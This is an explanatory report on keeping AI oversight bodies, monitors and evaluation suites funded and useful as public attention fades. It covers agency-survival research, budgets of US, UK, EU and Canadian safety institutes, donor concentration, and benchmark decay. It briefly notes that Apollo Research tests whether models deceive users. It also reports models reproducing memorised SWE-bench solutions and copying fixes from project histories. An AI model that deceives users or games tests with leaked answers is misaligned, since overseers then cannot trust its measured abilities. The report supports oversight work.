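# Keeping AI oversight funded and working after the initial money and attention fade

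## What oversight infrastructure is and why support for it fades

Oversight infrastructure for artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the tests, monitors, teams and institutions that check what AI systems can do and how they behave. Most of it is a few years old. An oversight body is any organisation that runs part of it, whether a government office, a non-profit or a team inside an AI company. Many of these bodies started during a burst of public concern, with funding for a few years at most, but the need to check AI systems has no end date. Keeping such a body going is a separate problem from designing a good test or hiring a team.

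The infrastructure comes in four kinds:

- An evaluation suite is a maintained set of tests, with the software that runs and scores them. Researchers at Stanford University released HELM in 2022, a suite that puts many language models through the same tasks so that anyone can compare the scores.
- A monitoring system is the equipment, software and staff that watch continuously for a danger. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers news reports of harm from AI around the world.
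- A red team is a group of people who attack or misuse a system on purpose, to find its weaknesses before others do. Microsoft has had one for AI since 2018.
- A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

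All of these need upkeep, meaning the yearly work and money that keep a test, monitor or team as useful as it was when new. A test loses most of its value once every new model passes it. If a monitor stops for a year, the gap in its record may be impossible to fill.

### The issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of why public concern rises and falls is *Up and down with ecology*, by the economist Anthony Downs (1972). Downs was writing about the environment, then a newly popular cause in the US. He thought that attention to most domestic problems goes through five stages, largely regardless of changes in the problems themselves.

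1. Pre-problem. The bad condition already exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be once the public takes an interest.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Dramatic events make people notice. Along with the alarm comes confidence that the country can fix the problem fairly soon, partly because voters press politicians to promise that every problem has a solution.
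3. Realising the cost. People gradually learn that a real solution would take a lot of money and some sacrifice by large groups, because the arrangements behind the problem benefit somebody. Smog comes from cars, for example, and millions of people want to keep driving.
4. Decline of interest. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and push it away, and others are bored. By then another issue is usually entering stage two.
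5. Post-problem. The issue drops into a long period of low attention with occasional revivals. Programs and organisations that date from the enthusiastic stage mostly carry on.

The last stage matters most for oversight bodies, and Downs was fairly optimistic about it. His example is the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government founded in the 1960s for its War on Poverty. In 1972 the office still existed and some of its programs were doing well, though it had far less money than it needed to reduce poverty decisively. But Congress replaced the office with a successor in 1975, and the successor closed in 1981.

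Downs based the issue-attention cycle on impressions, without measuring it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea by counting 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and mid-1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, such as the 1940s for defence, the 1960s for welfare and the 1970s for energy. Reorganisation peaked when public concern did, or just after.

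Activity fell after the peak, but where the data allowed a comparison, it averaged 66% more after the peak decade than before it. Much of this later activity was what Peters and Hogwood call succession, in which a new organisation takes over the same problem or clients from an old one. In commerce, a wave of creations in the 1930s was followed by a decade in which 76% of all changes were successions. So Downs was roughly right that government stays involved after the public moves on, but a body founded at the peak is likely to be merged, split or renamed in the quieter years, when few outsiders are watching. The counts cover only organisations, and don't measure how much money the survivors had or how well they worked.

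### Why prevention gets too little support

Any public cause can go through this cycle. Oversight has a further disadvantage because its product is the absence of harm. Economists class this kind of protection as a public good, meaning that nobody can keep others from benefiting and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. People therefore have little reason to pay for it themselves, and not much more reason to campaign for it.

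Suppose a monitoring system costs $10 million a year and prevents $100 million of harm a year, spread evenly over the 340 million people in the US. Each person gains about 30 cents a year, too little to justify writing a letter in support of the system. But a single company that loses $5 million a year to delays from the monitoring has a strong reason to hire a lobbyist. Two of the conditions under which Downs expected attention to fade are similar: most people do not suffer much from the problem, and the arrangements that cause it bring real benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority.

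Successful prevention is also invisible. If a red team finds a flaw and the developer fixes it before release, an outsider cannot tell that there was ever a flaw. Failures, however, are easy to see. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) observe in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that government agencies seldom make the news, and that when they do, the news is usually bad.

The upkeep of oversight infrastructure must be funded in every budget, so each budget is a chance to cut it. A cut saves money immediately, but the harm may take years to appear, and by then the person who made the cut has often left the job. Restoring what was lost is also difficult, and Carpenter and Lewis consider it virtually impossible to recreate the same agency after closing it.

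### Four ways a body ends or fails

A body lapses when its legal authority or funding ends because nobody renewed it in time. Some laws contain a sunset clause, which ends a program on a set date unless the legislature acts. In the US, a body can also keep its legal authority but close because it has no appropriation, the law that lets it spend money, usually for one year. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) describes how the new Republican majority in Congress denied the US Bureau of Mines its appropriation in 1995. The bureau closed within three months, with the loss of more than 1,200 jobs. Congress did this on purpose, but a body also stops if legislators forget to vote to continue it or run out of time.

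A gradual loss of funding is harder to spot. The budget shrinks, or stays flat while costs rise, and staff drop the work outsiders are least likely to miss. Carpenter and Lewis write that budget cuts had arguably left two former US transport regulators, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board, "effectively dead" before they were formally abolished. They consider such cases rare, and often a prelude to abolition.

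An oversight body is captured when it is steered away from the public's interests and toward those of the people it oversees or a political patron. This happens partly because bodies that give unwelcome answers can be closed. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) describes the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which angered members of Congress with its forecasts of cotton prices. President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary later closed the bureau and gave its functions to two other agencies.

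An oversight body's methods can also go out of date while its staff and budget stay intact. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Organizational Demography*, treat obsolescence as a danger for old organizations and give a steamboat inspection service as their example. This happens much faster in AI, where an evaluation suite can stop distinguishing strong models from weak ones within a year or two of its release.

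When a body lapses, it has clearly ended. In the other three cases, the body can keep publishing reports under the same name while doing little of its job. Studies of survival miss this kind of failure because they count formal endings.

### How long government bodies last

For much of the twentieth century, political scientists assumed that government agencies almost never close. Herbert Kaufman tested this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by listing the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 and checking which still existed in 1973. Of the 175 agencies, 27 (about 15%) no longer existed. The method favours survivors because it misses agencies that Congress created and closed between those years, such as one that lasted from 1930 to 1940, and because many of the 1923 agencies carried out the oldest functions of the state. Boin and colleagues note that Kaufman admitted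 his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

Lewis started from births instead. From the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of closed agencies, Lewis took 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the close of that period. The article gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Lewis then looked for causes with a hazard model. The hazard is the chance that an agency ends at a given age, provided that it has lasted until then:

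h(t) = limit, as Δt goes to 0, of Pr(ended by t + Δt, given alive at t) / Δt

Lewis used a version called the Cox model, which estimates how much each circumstance multiplies the hazard without assuming how the hazard changes with age. The hazard was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, since an agency under threat then had fewer defenders in power. It more than tripled when unified control passed from one party to the other. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

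Carpenter and Lewis proposed a model in which an agency's risk of being closed rises at first and then falls. The usual view, which Downs had put forward in an earlier book, was that the risk is highest at birth and falls steadily as the agency gathers clients and allies. In Carpenter and Lewis's model, a politician cannot observe an agency's quality and learns about it only from scandals and failures, which are random and infrequent. Closing an agency is costly and hard to undo, so the politician waits until the evidence passes a threshold. A new agency has produced no evidence, so its risk starts near zero. The risk climbs as bad news comes in, and falls once most of the failure-prone agencies have gone.

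The data fit the model fairly well. Of 398 non-temporary agencies in Lewis's set, 57% had ended by the close of 1997, and the risk of ending peaked at about five years of age. The fitted curves put the peak somewhere between five and twelve years. Under the model, quiet years do not hurt an oversight body's chances of survival, but a visible blunder in its first decade might.

They also found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the federal deficit was high, apparently because closing an agency costs money in the short run. Later work has not settled this. Kuipers and colleagues list some studies in which tight budgets raised the risk of closure and others in which they made no difference.

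In 2010 Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied federal programs rather than the agencies that run them. They followed all 2,059 programs established between 1971 and 2003 and found that programs were cut, changed or ended more often when control of Congress changed hands, according to *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, from UChicago News. In its first ten years, a program has a 4% to 5% chance each year of changing substantially or ending, and a 1% chance of ending outright, according to a discussion of the research from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. It adds that about 15% end within 20 years, and that programs that survive their first decade or so are much more likely to continue unaltered.

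AI oversight bodies are perhaps most like organisations created in a crisis. Boin and colleagues studied 63 federal bodies set up in 1933–1936 under President Roosevelt's New Deal. More than half (54%) closed within 12 years, and only 16 remained by 2007. Most of the closures (83%) came when the Democrats, who had founded the bodies, held both the presidency and Congress. Bodies created by executive or departmental order lasted 8.5 years on average, compared with 31.3 for the rest, but only eight were created this way.

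| Study | Bodies counted | Ended | Chance of ending, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 agencies alive in 1923, checked in 1973 | 15% | 0.3% |
| Lewis | 426 agencies created 1946–1997 | 59% | 3.8% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 of the same agencies | 57% | 3.6% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal bodies, followed to 2007 | 75% | 2.5% |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | 2,059 programs created 1971–2003 | 15% within 20 years | 1% outright, 4–5% with major changes |

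For Lewis, for Carpenter and Lewis, and for the New Deal bodies, the last column is the number of endings divided by the combined years that all bodies in the sample existed. At a steady 3.8% a year, half of a group of agencies would be gone in about 18 years, compared with two centuries at Kaufman's rate.

Much of the gap comes from sampling, since Kaufman's method missed any body that was created and abolished between the two dates. Much of the rest comes from how an ending is defined. Lewis counts an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed, even if its staff carried on elsewhere. This measure is closer to the 4–5% of programs that changed or ended each year than to the 1% that disappeared, so the two sets of results agree better than they first appear to. A reasonable reading is that a young US government body has around a 4% chance each year of losing its identity,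 and a much smaller chance of disappearing along with its work.

The dispute over definitions applies to AI. In 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute as CAISI and changed its remit. Some of the researchers Kuipers and colleagues review would count this as the end of one organisation and the start of another, because even a change of name can show a government exerting control. Others would say the same institute adapted and survived.

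Across the studies in one review, an average of 54% of public organisations ended during the period studied. Bodies with a firm legal basis or regulatory powers tended to last longer than advisory bodies and those with a sunset clause. None of this research covers a company's red team or a grant-funded group that maintains tests. A manager or donor can close such groups without asking a legislature, so they probably end at a higher rate than public organisations do.

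### Attention in late 2026

Public concern about AI risk is now high. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Eight in ten US adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and as many want it to prioritise protecting workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with different wording and finds more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

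These polls measure how worried people are about AI, but not how they would rank it against other problems when money is short. Worry also differs by party. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Given what Lewis found about changes of party control, an oversight body that only one party values is in a weak position even if overall worry is high.

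Attention to AI might last longer than Downs would predict. On his account, a problem fades fastest once it no longer excites people, and AI still does. But AI could stay in the headlines while interest shifts from safety testing to jobs or something else, and a testing body would lose support anyway. There may not be much time to decide what to secure before attention falls. AISI and the forerunner of CAISI both date from late 2023, so they will turn five around the time of the 2028 presidential election. The US agencies in Carpenter and Lewis's data were most at risk at that age.

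## Who pays for AI oversight today and how exposed it is

AISI in the UK has a spending plan to March 2030, more than five years after its founding. CAISI in the US is funded until December 11, 2026. Other oversight bodies rely on donations, paid work for AI companies, or free computing from the companies they test.

### The United States

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. Congress sets CAISI's budget within NIST's, in an explanatory statement that accompanies the appropriation. The statement for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), as quoted by the newsletter Federal Budget IQ, sets aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI. The statement sets no minimum for CAISI, so NIST could give it less than $10 million without departing from the statement.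 Advocates tend to drop the "up to". For example, a letter from 26 organisations to House appropriators (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026) describes the $10 million as allocated to CAISI.

CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's actual fiscal 2026 funding at about $15 million, because a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for government technology, was spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. A third of CAISI's fiscal 2026 money therefore came from a loan that covered only two years, and without a larger appropriation its budget drops back to $10 million.

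*NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by Gates and Szakal (2026), sets out NIST's plan to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. IFP gives the request as $27 million. Both use the same $11 million base, which is slightly above what Congress allowed for 2026.

The increase would come while the rest of NIST shrinks. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. If that total includes CAISI's extra $17 million, the other laboratory programs would lose about $132 million, or 16%. CAISI would then depend heavily on continued White House support, since other NIST programs would have good uses for the money.

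Congress has not settled NIST's budget. The president asked for $854 million. The House version has $1.3 billion, including about $275 million for local projects that individual members requested, but provides slightly less for NIST's laboratories than the president requested. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of a bill from November 2026, lists $1.1 billion for NIST. How much CAISI receives depends on a deal between the two chambers.

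Fiscal 2027 began on October 1 without that deal, so NIST is running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that normally holds spending at the previous year's rate. The resolution expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. If Congress passes neither a budget nor another stopgap by then, CAISI's funding lapses, along with that of every other agency still waiting for a budget. The foundation, which campaigns for research funding, also describes growing concern in Congress that agencies delay, redirect or fail to spend money even after legislators have approved it.

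The budget calendar adds to the uncertainty. In June 2026, NIST was preparing its fiscal 2028 request while Congress was still working on the fiscal 2027 budget. A manager at CAISI has to argue for money more than a year ahead, without knowing how many people the current year's budget will support.

How much CAISI needs depends on what it is supposed to do. IFP estimated the cost of the staff, computing and contracts needed for the tasks in the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. It put the total at $26 million a year for a limited CAISI that ran basic evaluations and $84 million for one equipped for every task. IFP advocates for this funding and signed the letter to appropriators, but even its larger estimate may be too low. It assumes that evaluation suites can run for many years before they need major updates, and AI tests have often become outdated much sooner.

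The House science committee advanced a bill in June to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that the need is closer to $100 million.

An institute can lose its staff and its purpose even if its appropriation is safe. In February 2025, US news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, mostly people in their first year or two of federal service. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, was barely a year old, so most of its staff were recent hires. The institute survived, but in June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave it its present name and a mission more focused on national security and foreign AI. He didn't need a vote in Congress, because no statute defined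 the institute's purpose.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes continued pressure on CAISI in 2026. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Testing continued and the appropriation didn't change, so CAISI's budget alone would not have shown either intervention.

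### The United Kingdom

AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, by Transformer's count. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In its research budget plans, DSIT (2025) gives AISI £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year for four years, up to 2029/30. (British financial years run from April to March.)

For a public body this is an unusually long commitment, and it lets AISI offer people jobs and sign computing contracts that last longer than a year. But the sum does not rise with prices. If prices go up by 2% a year, the £60 million for the fourth year is worth this much in the prices of the first:

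£60 million / 1.02³ = £56.5 million

The drop is larger when measured from the £66 million of 2025/26. In that year's prices, the final £60 million is worth £55.4 million, 16% less than AISI had before the plan began. A cut of that size is hard to reconcile with DSIT's description of the funding as enough to maintain current operations. An assumption of 2% annual inflation is also probably too low for a body that competes with AI companies for staff. If AISI's own costs rise by 5% a year, the £60 million in the fourth year will buy what £51.8 million bought in the plan's first year.

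Other parts of the same budget grow. The National Measurement System, which pays for the UK's measurement laboratories, rises 11%, from £131 million in 2026/27 to £145 million in 2029/30. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, gets about 8% more over the same period. A flat budget is easy to defend in any one year because nobody has to announce a cut, but over four years it has the same effect as a cut.

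The plan can also change. DSIT calls its figures a guide and says it may move money between years or away from investments that deliver less than expected. The government intends to hold another spending review in 2027, and a general election is due by August 2029, during the last year of the plan. AISI has no statute of its own, so ministers could shrink, merge or close it without passing a law.

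### The European Union and Canada

The EU AI Office is a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, not a separate agency. It had more than 125 staff in 2025. That year the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with assessing the risks of general-purpose models. The money comes from the EU budget, which member states agree on for seven years at a time. The current period ends in December 2027.

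The AI Office has stronger legal backing than the American and British institutes, because the EU's AI Act makes the Commission responsible for supervising the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission could rename or divide the office, but it would still have to supervise those models until the EU changed the law. The act does not specify how many people must do this work or how well, so the work is more likely to be understaffed or done poorly than to stop.

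Canada set aside C$50 million over five years, starting in 2024/25, for its own AI safety institute. That averages C$10 million a year, roughly half of what CAISI had in fiscal 2026. This initial funding ends in March 2029. To win its first renewal, the institute will have to compete with whatever is in the news by then, like most research centres that begin with a single multi-year grant.

### Non-profit evaluators and their donors

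Some of the best-known tests of advanced AI come from small private organisations. METR, in Berkeley, California, measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete on their own. Its largest known funding is $17 million committed in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings together wealthy donors to support a few large projects. METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations but has relied on those companies for free access to models and free computing credits.

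Apollo Research, in London, tests whether AI models deceive the people who use them. It began in 2023 with philanthropic grants, with Open Philanthropy as an important early donor, and has since added commercial work for AI developers. This work makes Apollo less dependent on donors but creates a risk that it will evaluate its clients too leniently.

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest donor in AI safety. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By informal estimates, it has provided more than half of all philanthropic spending on AI safety. These estimates are rough, partly because people disagree about which work counts as safety, and new donors could have lowered the share since. But a decision by the organisation to cut this funding would almost certainly affect most of the field.

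If one donor provides 60% of a field's money and cuts its giving by a quarter, the field loses 15% of its income. To make up for that, the other donors together would have to give 37.5% more, just when dozens of organisations were all asking them for money. Having grants from four foundations does not make an evaluator much safer if three of those foundations get their money from the same person.

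This happened on a smaller scale in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, was less than a year old and had already become one of the larger donors to AI safety. Some grantees never received the money it had promised them. Others, including the Alignment Research Center, where METR started as a project, decided to return what they had received. The grantees had not caused the loss, and no evaluation of their work could have warned them of it.

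Some journalism about oversight depends on the same donor. Transformer, which covers AI policy and reported CAISI's troubles in detail, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding this field, some non-profit evaluators would lose income in the same year as a publication that might have reported on the consequences.

### Who could repeat a test next year

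A budget does not show whether a body could run its tests again if a supplier withdrew. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, propose a framework for judging this. They call it PAAI, after the four things an assessor looks at:

- Power. Who decides what to test and how to score it, and who controls the computing, data, funding and access to models? Adan and colleagues call these design authority and infrastructure authority.
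- Access. On what terms can the evaluator use those resources, for how long, and can it renew them?
- Adequacy. Is the test rigorous, and does it fit the place where people will use the AI?
- Independence. Can the evaluator choose what to test, publish the results and keep going without anyone else's approval?

The most important distinction within power is between control over a study's design and access to computing. An evaluator that designs its own tests on borrowed computers has control that one annotating data for somebody else's study lacks, even if the final report lists both as authors. Extra computing time would help the designer but do little for the annotator.

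Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African projects from November 2022 to December 2025, selected from more than 200 candidate sources. Three researchers coded every project separately, then discussed their disagreements. In four projects, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and all or most of the design. In five, Africans led the design but had no infrastructure of their own. In the other three, Africans led the design and held at least part of the infrastructure.

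Only two projects were highly independent. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used a Hewlett Foundation grant for a study of speech recognition. SAfriSenti, a South African project on detecting sentiment in text, had no outside funding and relied on university hardware, some paid cloud computing and volunteer annotators. By contrast, IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, needed separate applications to five sources of short-term computing support.

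The sums involved can be very small. Sunbird's study took about 20 hours on one specialised AI chip (a GPU), which would cost something like $100 to rent. A European study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer-grade chip, but no African institution designed it or did the analysis. In cases like these, the shortage is of permanent staff and the authority to choose the research questions.

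Adan and colleagues conclude that project funding is "poorly suited" to ongoing evaluation. A grant pays for one study and then ends, but developers keep updating their models, which then need to be tested again. Repeated testing takes a permanent team, dedicated computing and a mandate that lasts for years. None of the 12 projects documented all three. Kenya's AI safety institute came closest, with a team and a multi-year mandate but no publicly documented computing of its own.

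The argument is plausible, but the African cases are weaker evidence for it than they look. A search for evaluation projects will mostly find projects, which are temporary. The researchers also worked from public documents, so they counted an arrangement as missing if nobody had written about it. And they treated a philanthropic grant as belonging to the evaluator, because the donor can't withdraw it during the funded period. Sunbird can therefore score high on independence without having secured computing for its next study, and an evaluator with a good score could still close next year.

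They also looked at three joint tests by an international network of ten safety institutes, most of them in rich countries. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya and Canada contributed translations and analysis, and Kenya also built new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record of either running a model in any of the tests. So a national budget does not by itself give an institute practice in running tests. The documents don't show whether Canada was excluded or agreed to do something else.

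The same distinction applies to better-funded bodies. METR controls how it spends its donations, but a company could end METR's free credits or access to a model. Government institutes also need the companies' cooperation. CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements, and Transformer points out that no AI company is legally required to listen to CAISI. A body with enough money to pay its staff for ten years could still lose access to the models it tests.

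### Largest payers and end dates

In the table, the end date is the last day of the money now approved or planned, and renewal is possible in every case.

| Body | Largest payer | That payer's share | Money ends | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Congress, by yearly appropriation | About two-thirds in fiscal 2026; a federal loan covered the rest | December 11, 2026 | Congress, by not funding it; the commerce secretary, by reorganising it |
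| AISI (UK) | DSIT | All of its core budget | March 2030, as planned | Ministers, without a new law |
| EU AI Office | The EU budget | All | December 2027 | The Commission could break it up, but only a new law could remove its duties |
| Canada's institute | The federal government | All of its founding money | March 2029 | The federal government |
| METR | Donors in the Audacious Project | Unclear; $17 million committed in 2024 | Unclear | Its donors; AI companies could stop free access and credits |
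| Apollo Research | Unclear; a mix of grants and commercial work | Unclear | Varies by grant and contract | Its donors and customers |

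## Working out what needs upkeep and what it costs

Before asking anyone for upkeep money, a manager needs an inventory of the parts that wear out. For a team that tests AI models and monitors their use, most of it looks like this:

| Part | How it decays | Rough life | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Saturation: the best models all score about the same, usually near the maximum | Months to two years | Harder questions |
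| Questions | Contamination: models saw the questions or answers in training | Starts on publication | New questions, kept private |
| Answer keys and scoring code | Faults that were there from the start | Until an audit finds them | Several experts check each question |
| Software that runs the test | Outside programs and websites that it relies on change | Months | Repairs, then a trial run |
| Tools the AI uses during the test | Newer models work with different tools | One or two model generations | New tools, then re-testing of older models |
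| AI models that grade answers | Developers retire them, or better graders appear | About a year | A new grader, checked against human marks |
| A monitor's alarm threshold | A new model or product changes what normal use looks like | One release | Recalibration on examples that people have labelled |

The lives are estimates, and the evidence is best for questions.

### How long tests stay useful

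Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance could produce. For scores s₁ and s₅, written as fractions, and a test of n questions:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

S = exp(−R²)

S runs from 0 to 1, and 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. If the best model gets 90% on a 500-question test and the fifth-best gets 88%, R is 0.21 and S is 0.96, so the top five models are practically tied.

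By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, but that count depends heavily on how the formula treats n. A standard error normally uses n. Akhtar and colleagues used its square root so that a few very large tests wouldn't dominate. With n instead, S in the example falls to 0.36, which they would call moderate. When they made this change across the whole sample, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. The index is therefore more useful for choosing which test to replace first than for counting how many are saturated.

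Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often (about 55% of those over five years old, compared with 43% of those under two), but the trend was not statistically significant. The sample includes only benchmarks with reasonably current scores, so it misses tests that people abandoned early, much as Kaufman's list missed short-lived agencies. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Larger tests were also less saturated, partly because the formula gives a lower S as the test size, n, rises.

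People who build AI tests say the tests don't stay useful for long. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the host said most benchmarks last months and the best last a year or two. One of the best was GPQA, a set of science questions that experts wrote and tried out on each other. It appeared in late 2023 and lasted about two years, according to Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, dropped the hardest version of GPQA from its index in September because models had saturated it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate in months.

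Burnham doesn't see this as a disaster, since a saturated test still shows that models can do the task. But for safety work, it is often more important to show that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, and only a test that models still fail can show this. By early 2026, leading models could do all but perhaps a dozen tasks in METR's main suite, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026). METR could still use the suite to compare older models, but the suite was becoming less useful for ruling out abilities in new ones.

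### SWE-bench Verified, August 2024 to February 2026

SWE-bench Verified shows how one test can decay in several ways. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, tested whether models could fix real bugs reported in 12 open-source software projects. A fix passed if it satisfied checks written by the project's developers. Some of those checks were unfair, so OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each. It published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and AI companies soon adopted the set as a standard measure of coding ability.

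By early 2026, the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the checks demanded a detail that the problem never mentioned. In one case, a solution failed unless it contained a function with the exact name `get_annotation`.
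- In 18.8%, the checks covered extra features. One problem described a single bug, but its checks came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

That makes 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole test. A model relying on skill alone would struggle to get much above 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. There may have been more faults, because the audit covered only problems that o3 found difficult and so would have missed most checks that were too lenient.

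Contamination also made high scores hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. In one of them, the model's written reasoning used a software option's name, which the problem did not give. OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the problems, their solutions, and up to 15 turns to get the same details from three models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced parts of solutions or problem texts. Google's model did so after seeing only a problem's ID number.

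On February 23, 2026, 18 months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The replacement didn't last either. Top scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Another auditor had checked the full set and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The auditor writes in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* that they reported the problem to the project and got no reply.

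Both tests took their material from public software projects, where developers write checks for their own changes rather than for an exam. Careful review of a finished test did not fix this problem, and it takes a lot of work. For SWE-bench Pro, an automatic filter picked out 286 suspect tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one, for a total of 1,430 reviews. Assuming each review takes an hour and an engineer costs $100 an hour, the audit would cost $143,000.

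Smaller faults also limit scores. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. Software breaks too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 16 problems, out of 500, that Epoch AI leaves out because they don't run reliably on its computers. Some, for instance, need internet access or rely on incompatible versions of other programs. Unpaid volunteers maintain many such programs and have no obligation to an evaluation team.

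### Private questions, replacement and version numbers

Private questions are the usual defence against contamination, but they can't prevent saturation, because models also improve at the skill itself. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but their sample had only four private ones, too few to show much. Outsiders could audit SWE-bench Pro because it had a public set of 731 tasks, but a team that keeps its questions private must pay for that checking as well as for security. A compromise is to publish most of a test and hold back the rest. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a test in which AI rebuilds whole programs without seeing the original code, keeps 3 of its 25 programs private.

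Replacing tests works better on a schedule, before they stop being useful. Artificial Analysis removed three popular tests at once in version 4.0 of its index, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. It later moved changes planned for version 5 into versions 4.2 and 4.3, because models were improving too quickly for it to wait.

Frequent changes make it difficult to compare scores over time, so each test needs a version number. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains the evaluation harness, a widely used program for running language-model tests. Every test in it has a version number, which appears beside the score. If someone corrects a question or the scoring, the number goes up, and readers know not to compare the new score with old ones. Epoch AI also keeps a dated log of changes. In February 2026 it upgraded the tools and limits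 for SWE-bench Verified and called the result version 2.0.0. Scores rose significantly with no change to the models, so Epoch AI re-tested the most important ones and took earlier results off its main graph. A team that budgets only for new models will not have money for this kind of re-testing.

### The price of expert questions

New questions are expensive because they have to be difficult for the best models. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that they will get more so. In their model, the usefulness d of a question depends on its difficulty θ, the ability c of the best AI models, and how far developers or models have already been exposed to it, z, from 0 to 1:

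d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

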